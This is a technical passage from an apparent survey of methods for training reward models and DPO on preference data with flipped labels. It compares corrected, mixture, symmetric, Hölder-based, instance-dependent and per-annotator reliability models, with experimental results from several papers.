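When some labels are flipped, the mixture has 3 to 7% lower error than the corrected loss. This fits the theory, in which the mixture uses all the information in the labels. The conservative loss does worse than a loss that ignores the flips, as expected from its double shrinkage.

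The first row shows how much performance drops when a method assumes flips that do not exist, because every method that assumed a flip rate had to use a positive one. Performance drops most with the corrected loss, because that loss keeps decreasing as margins grow.

Most of the improvement is in the scale of the rewards. The direction of the fitted weight vector determines how the model ranks responses. Luo and colleagues measured the angle between this vector and the true one, which averaged 0.383 over the four positive flip rates for both the log loss and the corrected loss, and 0.374 for the mixture. Developers who only need a ranking would therefore have gained almost nothing from either correction. The simulated features were Gaussian, and with such features random flips do not bias the direction of an ordinary fit.

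The losses differed more when the flips were limited to obvious pairs, those with a true margin of at least 3.5, and made up 5 or 10% of all labels. The angle was 0.150 for the log loss, 0.147 for the corrected loss and 0.093 for the mixture, compared with 0.078 for a fit to clean labels. By down-weighting strongly contradicted labels, the mixture removed about four fifths of the increase in angle that the flips caused under the log loss, even though the flips violated its assumption of a constant rate.

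These results depend on having clean validation labels, between 400 and 1,600 of them. Developers who had that many could also train on them.

### Losses that need no flip rate

If a loss could tolerate flips without knowing their rate, developers would not have to choose ε at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. Averaging such a loss over flips gives

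(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Flips rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the same rewards minimize it whatever the flip rate. However, symmetric losses recover only the order of the responses, not the size of the margins.

One of these losses, the sigmoid loss 1 − p, matches the mixture loss up to a constant and a scale factor when the assumed flip rate ε is close to one half. Since q = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), −log q is then approximately log 2 − 2(1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which decreases linearly in p, as 1 − p does. The unhinged loss 1 − z, which the rescaled corrected loss approaches in the same limit, is also symmetric.

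Nishimori and colleagues tested these losses on reward models that scored images of handwritten digits. Each image's true reward was its digit, and the training labels were 10,000 Bradley–Terry choices with added flips. After 100 passes over the data, the models ranked new pairs with the following accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
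| Log loss | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

A hundred passes give the network plenty of opportunity to memorize flipped labels, and the log loss pushes it to do so. The sigmoid loss has almost no gradient on labels that the model strongly contradicts. The test did not include the mixture or the corrected loss, but the large gap between the sigmoid and unhinged losses is indirect evidence that the mixture would do better than the corrected loss when a network is trained with a high assumed flip rate.

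### Language models trained on flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against reference responses. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on a similar number of UltraFeedback comparisons, and a separate reward model judged its answers against those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. Both groups set the flip rate in the corrected loss to the rate at which they had flipped the labels. The table shows win rates in percent, which are comparable within a column but not between the two models.

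| Method | Llama, no flips | Llama, 40% flipped | Qwen, no flips | Qwen, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (DPO) | 60.3 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| Conservative | 60.2 | 54.4 | – | 29.9 |
| Unbiased corrected | 60.4 | 55.2 | – | 40.0 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 60.7 | – | – |
| PLC-DPO | – | – | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | – | – | 52.8 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, estimates a separate reliability weight for every comparison. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin to set how far it treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie.

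The corrected loss did not help Llama. It helped Qwen by 5.5 points at 30% flips, but only after the second epoch. After one epoch, Qwen's win rate was 26.8 with the corrected loss and 26.4 with plain DPO. Small margins may be part of the explanation. At a margin of zero, the log, conservative, corrected and mixture losses have the same gradient up to a constant factor, and the optimizers commonly used for language models largely cancel such factors, so the losses can differ only once the margins have grown. On IMDb, however, the corrected loss was already ahead after a third of an epoch.

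The methods that did best also beat plain DPO when no flips were added. The sigmoid loss led by 3.0 points on unflipped labels and by 5.2 points at 40% flips, so more than half of its lead at 40% does not depend on the added flips. That part may come from errors already in UltraFeedback, or from a change in how far training moves the model. RW-DPO's average win rate was higher with 30% flips than with none, which better handling of flips cannot explain.

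Ranking accuracy matters more than win rate for reward modelling, and here ranking the methods by accuracy reverses their order by win rate. On clean test comparisons after training with 30% flips, Qwen's implicit reward was 66.9% accurate with the conservative loss, 65.3% with the log loss, 64.3% with the corrected loss and 61.2% with RW-DPO.

Cho and colleagues tested label smoothing on three language models without adding flips. On UltraFeedback prompts, it lost slightly to plain DPO every time, with win rates between 46.8% and 49.2%.

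Their table also includes "rDPO", the usual name for DPO with the corrected loss, but they credit it to different authors, so it may be a different method. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) attributes rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but prints the formula with a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes it the conservative loss. Results for "rDPO" are therefore comparable only between papers that define it the same way.

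None of these language-model experiments includes the exact mixture with a single assumed flip rate. The evidence for it comes from the simulations and, indirectly, from the sigmoid loss.

### What uniform flips leave out

Researchers can flip labels at random to compare the same dataset at several noise levels, but they control only the flips they add. If 10% of the labels were already flipped and the researchers flip a random 20% of all labels, the total rate is 26%, and a loss that assumes a 20% flip rate corrects too little.

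Some experiments also remove close pairs before adding flips, as Chowdhury and colleagues did on IMDb. This makes the flips stand out more than they would in ordinary preference data.

A more serious limitation is that flips that depend on content may agree with one another and look like a preference. A model can average out random flips because they contradict the correct labels on similar pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested content-dependent flips by using a simple model of features such as response length to choose which UltraFeedback labels to flip. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B's implicit reward on clean test pairs.

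| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Unbiased corrected | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |

At 30% flips, plain DPO's accuracy fell by 12.8 points, from 68.2% to 55.4%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 30% random flips lowered it by 1.4 points, though the models and test sets differ. A correction with one flip rate for all labels helped little, and at 40% flips its accuracy on new pairs was slightly below 50%. Xu and colleagues kept accuracy at 70.8% by learning a flip rate for each comparison from the lengths of the responses. Length was one of the features that influenced the flips.

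The mixture with a single rate can help a little when flips are concentrated on certain pairs. Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that were more common on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true reward. With skewed features and 20% of labels flipped, the angle between the fitted and true weights was 0.424 for the log loss, 0.427 for the corrected loss and 0.386 for the mixture. The angle was 0.153 for a fit to clean labels, so most of the error from the flips remained.

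## Experiments that recover a hidden flip rate

Researchers who flip a known share of trusted labels can also check whether an estimator recovers that share without being given it. Okabe and colleagues ran this check on an estimator based on the exact mixture likelihood. They wanted to steer a generative model of crystals towards structures that materials scientists prefer, and to estimate what share of the scientists' recorded choices were mistakes (about 5%, by their estimate). Their reward model is a neural network that scores a crystal from its atomic structure.

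### A bounded loss in place of the log loss

The estimator computes the mixture probability q as usual, but it replaces −log q with the Hölder score:

ℓ(q) = {1 + γ[q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ)] − (1 + γ)q^γ} / γ

Okabe and colleagues set γ to 0.3, so the score of a single label can never exceed 1.3/0.3, or 4.33.

The Hölder score and the log loss are both strictly proper, but they weight pairs differently. The Hölder score's gradient is 6% larger than the log loss's on a pair with q = 0.5 and 43% smaller on a pair with q = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the label agrees with the rewards or contradicts them. The smaller gradient limits the influence of pairs about which the reward model is confidently wrong. It also makes the estimate of ε somewhat less precise, because lopsided pairs contain most of the information about it.

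### Four stages

The first stage fits the reward network and the flip rate ε together by gradient descent. The program writes ε as σ(a)/2 to keep it below one half. The random-response rate 2ε has a Beta(1, 4) prior, which favours low values and has a mean of 0.2, so the prior mean of ε is 0.1. The prior is weak. It adds a term of −3 log(1 − 2ε) to the total loss. At ε = 0.1 this term is 0.67, about the log loss of one label on an evenly matched pair.

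Okabe and colleagues keep the reward from this stage and discard the flip rate, which is too low because of memorization. They split the comparisons into five parts, train the reward on four and estimate ε only on the fifth. They put all votes on the same comparison in the same part so that the network can't memorize a vote on a pair that also appears in the held-out data. They train for the same number of passes in every split.

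The second stage freezes the reward. The program computes the margins z on the held-out comparisons, multiplies them all by a factor e^b, and chooses b and a provisional ε to minimize the Hölder score. A Gaussian prior stops the scale from growing without limit. A network's margins on new pairs are often too large, and without the rescaling, an ordinary prediction error with an inflated margin would look like a flip.

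The third stage determines how uncertain the estimate should be. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior. The Hölder score is not a log-likelihood, so the program multiplies the total score by a constant η, called the temperature, before combining it with the prior. A larger η gives a narrower posterior distribution.

The program chooses η so that the width of the posterior matches how much the estimate would vary across datasets. Let A be the average curvature of the score as ε changes, and B the variance of its slope across comparisons. With n comparisons, the estimate's variance is about B/(nA²), known as the sandwich variance, and the posterior's variance is about 1/(nηA). These are equal when η = A/B. With the log loss and a correct model, A equals B, so η is 1, which gives ordinary Bayesian inference. Okabe and colleagues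 use a two-parameter version of this calculation because errors in ε and in the scale are correlated.

The last stage averages over the scale instead of fixing it at its best value:

posterior(ε) ∝ ∫ prior(ε) · prior(b) · exp[−η Σ ℓ(qᵢ)] db, with qᵢ = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(e^b zᵢ)

The program evaluates this on a grid and reports the posterior mean and a 95% interval. It holds the fitted reward fixed and treats the comparisons as independent, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the reward and correlation between comparisons that share a crystal.

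### Known flips among computed labels

For the main test, Okabe and colleagues used 2,714 comparisons in which a formula labelled the crystal whose electrons have the flatter energy band as preferred. They reversed 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the labels at random and ran the estimator on each version, using the same crystals each time.

The labels come from a formula, so the lower-scoring item never wins and the original labels contain no Bradley–Terry randomness. But the network has to learn the formula from crystal structures, and it makes mistakes on held-out pairs. The test therefore shows whether the estimator can distinguish these mistakes from flipped labels.

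| Injected flip rate | Estimate | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are flips | Flips that are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | – | – | – |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 95 | 33% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 258 | 34% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 754 | 38% | 53% |

The estimates rise with the injected rate, and their root-mean-square error is 0.041. Almost all of this error comes from the highest rate, which the estimator overestimated by 0.078. This may be because a network trained on many flipped labels makes more confident mistakes, some of which the estimator counts as flips.

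The 95% interval contained the true rate at all three positive rates. It could not contain zero, because the posterior covers only rates above zero. Three successes are weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, because intervals that contained the true rate only 70% of the time would still do so all three times in about a third of such experiments.

The estimator is much better at estimating how many labels were flipped than at identifying which ones, as the last three columns of the table show. Okabe and colleagues ranked the labels by their flip posterior τ and flagged as many of the top labels as the estimated rate implied. At injected rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the flagged labels were 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as likely to be flips as labels chosen at random. Multiplying each ratio by its injected rate shows that only a third or slightly more of the flagged labels were flips,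 so deleting them would have removed about two correct labels for every flipped one.

When no labels were flipped, the highest flip posterior for any label was 0.33. The low estimated flip rate partly explains this, since at ε = 0.016 a label needs a margin below −4.1 before a flip becomes more likely than not.

A second check used a computed property of crystals, the highest vibration frequency of their acoustic phonons. The reward network put 5.4% of the 6,662 held-out pairs in the wrong order, although none of their labels were flipped. The estimator returned a flip rate of 0.009, so it attributed most of the network's errors to close pairs. This is better evidence than the 0.016 in the first test, because the network's error rate is known and six times the estimate.

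The 95% interval for the phonon labels was 0.006 to 0.012, which is probably too narrow. The held-out pairs come from about 395 materials, and each material appears in about 34 pairs, so one badly scored material can produce many errors. Okabe and colleagues also injected flips at rates from 0.05 to 0.30. For each unit increase in the injected rate, the estimate rose by 0.85 on these smaller crystals and by 0.995 on the full phonon database. The 95% intervals for both slopes contain 1, but they are wide, and the one for the smaller crystals runs from 0.54 to 1.16.

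### Approximate margins look like flips

The estimator needs the margin of every comparison. An ordinary reward model gives it directly as the difference between two scores. DPO for language models also gives it, because a language model can compute the probability of any response. Diffusion models, which generate crystals or images by removing noise step by step, have no practical way to compute the probability of a finished sample.

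Diffusion-DPO, the usual adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, replaces the missing probabilities with denoising errors. It adds noise to each sample, measures how much better the trained model removes the noise than the reference model does, and uses the difference in this improvement between the two samples as the margin. This approximation depends on the random noise, and parts of it have no meaningful scale.

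Okabe and colleagues avoid the approximation by training a separate reward r and defining the preferred distribution as the reference distribution multiplied by e^r and normalized. When two crystals have the same number of atoms, the normalizing constant cancels and the margin is exactly the difference in r, though r may not match anyone's true preferences.

They ran both margins through the same inference on the same 2,714 comparisons.

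| Injected flip rate | Estimate, exact margin | Estimate, approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.211 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.311 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.383 |

The approximate margin overstated the flip rate by 0.18 to 0.21 every time, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true rate. When no labels were flipped, it gave 193 labels a flip posterior above 0.95. The likelihood depends only on whether a label and its margin agree, so a correct label with a badly wrong margin has the same effect as a flipped label with a correct margin.

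The approximate estimates rise steadily with the injected flip rate, so a researcher who checked only for that trend would miss the error. The zero-flip condition exposes it, but requires labels known to be clean.

### A contamination share without a model of bad labels

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of outliers with Hölder–Bayes, which models only the clean data, whereas the flip model also specifies how a bad label arises. Hölder–Bayes multiplies the clean-data density by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of outliers, and leaves the outliers' distribution unspecified. To estimate ε, it raises the density of each observation to a power γ and averages the results. Outliers where the density is very low add almost nothing to this average, so the method estimates their share from how far the average falls below its expected value on clean data.

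This works well when outliers lie far from the clean data. In one simulation, the clean points came from a two-dimensional normal distribution and the outliers lay about seven standard deviations away. The estimates followed the true outlier share up to 0.4. In a regression test with a true share of 0.4, the estimates averaged 0.399 over 30 datasets. When there were no outliers, the method still estimated a share of 0.061 in the first test and 0.035 in the second. On real regression data, the estimate also includes observations that the model fits badly for other reasons, so Fujisawa and colleagues call ε a "model-relative audit fraction".

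A comparison has only two possible labels, so a flipped label cannot lie far outside the range of clean ones. This makes flips harder to find when the margin is small. According to their large-sample formula with γ = 2, applied to pairs with a known margin, the method would find 98% of flips at a margin of 4, 85% at 2, and only 43% at 0.85.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, had already brought a similar idea to preference labels. Their method, Hölder-DPO, trains a language model with a loss that ignores strongly contradicted labels. It then estimates the contaminated share from the probabilities p that the trained model gives to the recorded labels:

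ε̂ = 1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ))

If p is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every flipped one, each of the three means equals the share of correct labels, and the formula returns exactly the share of flips. Their experiments came close to these conditions. They repeated Chowdhury and colleagues' movie-review task, in which a classifier supplies the labels. The estimate was accurate for flip rates up to 0.2 and then levelled off. At a flip rate of 0.4, it was 0.24 with their default γ of 2 and 0.44 with a γ of 8. On dialogue data in which GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, the estimate was nearly perfect at every rate.

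The formula can give a positive flip rate even when no labels are flipped, because the worse response sometimes wins by chance. Suppose there are no flips, the better response in every pair has a 0.7 probability of being chosen, and the model has learned this probability perfectly. Then 70% of the recorded labels have p = 0.7 and 30% have p = 0.3. With γ = 2, the formula gives 1 − 0.58 × 0.37/0.248 = 0.135, an apparent contamination of 13.5% that comes entirely from Bradley–Terry randomness. The accurate results on movie reviews do not rule out this error, because the classifier always preferred the review with the higher reward.

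### A flip rate that depends on the comparison

Xu and colleagues keep the mixture likelihood but replace the single flip rate with a function of the comparison:

ε(x) = σ(ω·h(x) + ω₀)

Here the features h(x) are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The weights ω and ω₀ are estimated from the data. Because the differences are absolute, swapping the responses leaves the flip rate unchanged.

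Unlike the single rate, ε(x) can exceed one half. When it does, the gradient changes sign, so training on a label that prefers response A raises the reward of response B. If the flip model is right, a label that is almost certainly reversed is as informative as one that is almost certainly correct.

Training starts with a warm-up, in which the language model learns from the recorded labels with the ordinary DPO loss. It then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model, holding the other fixed each time. The flip model has only a few weights, and its inputs come from calculations that DPO already performs, so it adds little computation.

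In their tests with content-dependent flips, Xu and colleagues reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8 under a random model of the same logistic form. The fitted model could use only the length features. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Among the other methods, ROPO, the loss from Liang and colleagues, was the most accurate in every row.

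| Language model and dataset | Log loss | ROPO | Instance-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.2% with 10% of labels flipped and slightly higher with 40% flipped. The flips followed a fixed rule, so a model that learns the rule can reverse them and lose almost nothing. Random flips could not give this result, because they destroy information. The gain in the quality of generated answers was smaller. With 40% of labels flipped, Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% with ROPO.

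It is less clear why the method should find the right rule. If a group of long answers has reversed labels, the likelihood cannot show whether a script flipped them or annotators preferred the worse answer whenever both were long. A language model is flexible enough to represent such a preference.

The paper proves that the loss recovers the clean preferences if the flip model is already accurate. It also proves that gradient descent converges quickly to the right flip model if the preference probabilities are already correct, no pair is close to a tie, and the features vary in every direction. Neither proof shows that the data determine both the preferences and the flip model at once.

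In practice, the method depends on the language model learning a general preference from the unflipped majority before it learns the exceptions. The warm-up results support this. With 20% of the HH_Golden labels flipped and both models updated for 20 batches at a time, accuracy was 98.6% with the warm-up and 85.0% without it. Using fewer features also helps because it limits what the flip model can explain. Using margin size as a feature is especially risky because a flip rate that varies with the margin can have the same effect as any change in the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Xu and colleagues used all the features only on datasets without added flips, where they could not check the estimated rates.

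### A correction for every label

An earlier method, called R³M, has no flip rate at all. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate perturbation δ to the margin of each comparison, so the recorded choice has probability σ(z + δ). A penalty λ|δ| keeps most perturbations at zero. For a given reward, the best perturbation has a simple formula:

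δ = max[log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0]

The perturbation raises any margin below log(1/λ − 1) to that level, where the label's gradient is λ. The method therefore amounts to the log loss with its gradient capped at λ. Under the mixture, the gradient instead falls to zero as the label contradicts the rewards more strongly.

The penalty λ determines how many perturbations are nonzero, just as an assumed ε would, so counting them does not give the number of flips. With λ = 0.1, every label with a margin below 2.2 gets a nonzero perturbation, including correct labels on close pairs. With λ = 0.9, only labels with margins below −2.2 do.

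Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m the number of separate rewards to learn and n the number of comparisons. This bound goes to zero with more data only if the share of corrupted labels does too, so it does not at a constant flip rate. The theorem also sets the penalty on the perturbations to 1/n. Because the objective averages the log loss over n labels, a penalty this high makes the best value of every perturbation zero, and the method reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

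R³M does not require corrupted labels to be random. Bukharin and colleagues tested it in robotics simulations with different kinds of annotator error, including giving too much weight to the end of a clip, and it beat the ordinary loss on all three tasks.

RW-DPO, which gives every comparison its own reliability weight, can be about as accurate as the mixture likelihood even when the flips are uniform. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with flip rates of 10 to 40%, its average error in the reward weights was 0.381, compared with 0.385 for the mixture likelihood, which is the correct model for those data. Without flips, RW-DPO's error was 0.178, compared with 0.311 for the mixture, which still assumed a positive flip rate. A learned rate that can fall close to zero, like the one in Okabe and colleagues' estimator, should remove much of the mixture's disadvantage, but the simulations did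 not include a learned rate.

### Uneven flips with the same average

Okabe and colleagues showed that a staged fit can recover a uniform flip rate to within a few percentage points, at least up to a rate of 0.1, using a few thousand comparisons and a neural network that makes its own errors. Identifiability theory leaves open whether this is possible in practice. Their tests do not show what the estimator measures when flips are more common on some pairs than on others.

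To illustrate flips that depend on how close a pair is, suppose half of the pairs have a margin of 1 and the other half are so lopsided that annotators never choose the worse response. A fault reverses 10% of all labels, and the estimator fits one flip rate and one scale.

| Where the flips fall | Better response recorded, close pairs | Better response recorded, lopsided pairs | Estimated flip rate |
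|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 68.5% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Only on close pairs | 63.9% | 100% | 0 |
| Only on lopsided pairs | 73.1% | 80% | 0.20 |

In the second row, the estimator fits the flips as ordinary upsets by reducing the margin of the close pairs from 1 to 0.57. In the third, it increases that margin to 2.04. Both fits reproduce the recorded frequencies, so neither the loss nor a larger dataset would reveal the error.

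A single estimated rate therefore describes the clearest pairs in a dataset. Uniform injection cannot reveal this, because it gives the clearest pairs the same flip rate as all the others. Human annotators may well make more mistakes on long or technical comparisons, and if those comparisons also tend to be close, the estimate will be too low. Researchers could test for this by concentrating the injected flips on close pairs in one run and on clear pairs in another, with the same total number of flips in both.

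Experiments with computed labels also don't test whether the estimator can tell flips from genuine upsets, because those labels contain no upsets. Human choices contain many, and the estimator has to separate them from flips using the assumed shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Drawing the clean labels from a Bradley–Terry model before flipping them would test this separation, and drawing them from a different curve would show how much the estimate depends on the logistic shape.

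## Separate flip rates for each annotator

A single flip rate wastes information because it treats careful and careless annotators alike. Suppose half of the annotators never flip a label and the other half flip 40% of theirs, so the average flip rate is 0.2. On close pairs, a label with flip rate ε keeps a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of its information, so a model that uses the average rate keeps 36%. A model with separate rates keeps all the information in the careful annotators' labels and 4% of that in the careless annotators' labels, or 52% on average. On close pairs, knowing who produced each label therefore adds as much information as collecting 44% more labels.

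Separate rates also let the model learn from an annotator who is wrong most of the time. They add one parameter per annotator, which developers usually have to estimate from the same labels as the rewards.

### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT to rank items from comparisons by paid online workers. Annotator k keeps the Bradley–Terry choice with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability, and reverses it otherwise:

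q = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

This is the mixture likelihood with a flip rate of 1 − η_k, except that η_k can take any value between 0 and 1. When η_k = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η_k = 0.5, the annotator clicks at random and their labels have no effect on the fit. When η_k is below 0.5, the annotator reverses most labels, perhaps out of malice or because they misread the question.

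If p is the probability of choosing A, an annotator with a reliability of 0.2 records A as better than B with probability 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p). An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 records B as better than A with the same probability, so the two labels have the same effect on the rewards. If A and B start with equal rewards, either label pushes B above A with a gradient of 0.3.

With a reversed annotator, a unanimous vote for response A can make B more likely to be the better response. Suppose one response is so much better that annotators would always choose it if no labels were flipped, and before the vote A and B are equally likely to be that response. Two annotators with a reliability of 0.6 and one with a reliability of 0.2 all vote for A. The first two votes each multiply the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the third multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The final odds are 0.56,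 so A has a 36% chance of being better.

Crowd-BT gives each item its own reward instead of computing rewards with a network. If one group of items wins every comparison against another group, moving the groups further apart always raises the likelihood, so no finite rewards maximize it. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a virtual item. For each real item, they add two artificial labels, one in which it beats the virtual item and one in which it loses, and multiply their log-likelihood by a weight λ. Each pair of labels adds 1.39λ to the negative log-likelihood when the real and virtual items have equal rewards and 4.04λ when their rewards are 4 apart, which gently pulls all the rewards together.

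The fitting procedure alternates between improving the rewards with the reliabilities fixed and improving the reliabilities with the rewards fixed. The second step is easy because q is linear in η_k, so the log-likelihood has a single peak for each annotator. The joint problem is not concave, so the result depends on the starting values. Chen and colleagues recommend starting every η_k at 1, which makes the first step an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If most annotators may be unreliable, they recommend starting each η_k at the share of known-answer questions that annotator k got right.

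In a simulation with 100 items and 100 annotators whose reliabilities averaged 0.67, each of 4,000 pairs received one label. Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of all item pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the same number of labels covered only 200 pairs, with 20 labels each, the figures fell to 79.3% and 74.5%. Crowd-BT therefore does not need several labels on the same pair, because it can estimate an annotator's reliability using the rewards, which depend on everyone else's labels too. The estimated reliabilities had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones.

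### RE-PO and language models

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same likelihood to train language models, and fit it by EM. The E-step computes the probability that each recorded label is correct:

w = η_k p / q

Here w is one minus the flip posterior τ. The M-step trains the language model on the soft labels given by w and sets η_k to the average w of annotator k's labels. Because recomputing that average over the whole dataset would be slow, the program instead updates η_k after each small batch, moving it a tenth of the way towards the average w of the annotator's labels in that batch.

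RE-PO can also start from losses other than DPO's. It computes the loss L for the recorded label and for its reverse, and defines

p = σ(L_reversed − L_recorded)

For DPO, this formula recovers the Bradley–Terry probability σ(βm), where m is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. For other losses, it can change the method. IPO, for example, penalizes the squared distance between m and a target of 1/(2β). Substituting its loss into the formula gives p = σ(2m/β), which no longer sets a target for m. The robust version of IPO is therefore robust DPO with a different constant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original when the loss is not a likelihood.

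The main RE-PO experiments trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons built from UltraFeedback prompts. These datasets do not identify annotators, so RE-PO learned one reliability for all the labels. With DPO, this is equivalent to the mixture likelihood with a single learned flip rate. Earlier language-model experiments had not tested this because they used assumed rates.

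The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO that need no reference model.

| Loss | Mistral: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
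| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases, and label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. DPO with the unbiased corrected loss scored 28.1 on Mistral and 37.3 on Llama, both below plain DPO. Hölder-DPO scored 30.1 on Mistral and 39.3 on Llama.

The gain of 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues varied the starting reliability and the speed of its updates. With the other settings, scores ranged from 30.1 to 33.4, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points. With the two slowest update speeds, the win rate without the length correction was slightly below plain DPO's. The main experiments used the best settings, so the gain on a new dataset is likely to be smaller.

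Cao and colleagues learned separate reliabilities in only one of the experiments that measured win rates. It used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8 with plain DPO to 31.8 with RE-PO for Mistral, and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama. The gains were similar with a second judge model. But Cao and colleagues did not run RE-PO with a single shared reliability on MultiPref, and the gains are no larger than some of those with a shared reliability on UltraFeedback, so it is unclear how much the separate reliabilities contributed.

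Most of the learned reliabilities on MultiPref were close to 1, with a tail of lower values. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main peak moved closer to 1, whereas fully converged estimates would not depend on the starting value. Memorization may also raise the estimates, just as it lowers a single learned flip rate.

Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which the language model already gives the true choice probabilities, the annotator's pairs are not all ties, and the supply of labels is unlimited. Under repeated updates, the estimate then converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose annotators choose the better response with probability 0.9 on every pair, and one annotator has a reliability of 0.8. Starting from 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78, and approaches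 0.80.

The theorem doesn't cover learning the preferences and the reliabilities together, which is the hard part. Cao and colleagues tested this on a small language model with two simulated annotators. They gave one the original UltraFeedback labels and the other a copy with increasing amounts of added noise. RE-PO's estimates of both reliabilities stayed close to the true values, which they measured against GPT-4o's labels. They note, however, that the E-step could give high confidence to wrong labels if the language model starts with badly wrong preferences.

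### Annotators who err less on clear pairs

In Crowd-BT, an annotator who flips 20% of labels does so even when one response is gibberish. The trust-scaled model instead multiplies the margin by a factor α_k, so the recorded choice has probability

σ(α_k z)

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits this model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. Hosseini and colleagues use the same model in TriTrust-PBRL, which learns a reward network for simulated robots.

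The two models are equivalent for three kinds of annotator: one who follows the Bradley–Terry model (η = 1 or α = 1), one who clicks at random (η = 0.5 or α = 0), and one who reverses every label (η = 0 or α = −1). They differ for annotators in between. The table compares an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 to a trust-scaled annotator with α = 0.57, which gives the same behaviour at a margin of 1.

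| Lead of the better response | Recorded as better, η = 0.8 | Recorded as better, α = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 90.7% |
| 6 | 79.9% | 96.8% |

At a lead of 6, the probability of a wrong label is one in five under the flip model and about one in 31 under the trust-scaled model. If this annotator contradicts such a lead, the gradient under the flip model is 0.007, so the label has almost no effect on training. Under the trust-scaled model the gradient is 0.55, close to the largest value that this annotator's labels can have. Lowering α_k is the only way to reduce the effect of a misclick under the trust-scaled model, and it also weakens the annotator's correct labels.

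The flip model errs in the opposite direction for annotators who know little about a subject but can still recognise gibberish. Their low error rate on clear pairs leads to a high estimate of η_k, so the model gives too much weight to their labels on close pairs. Developers could check which model fits their annotators better by seeing whether each person's error rate levels off above zero as pairs become more obvious.

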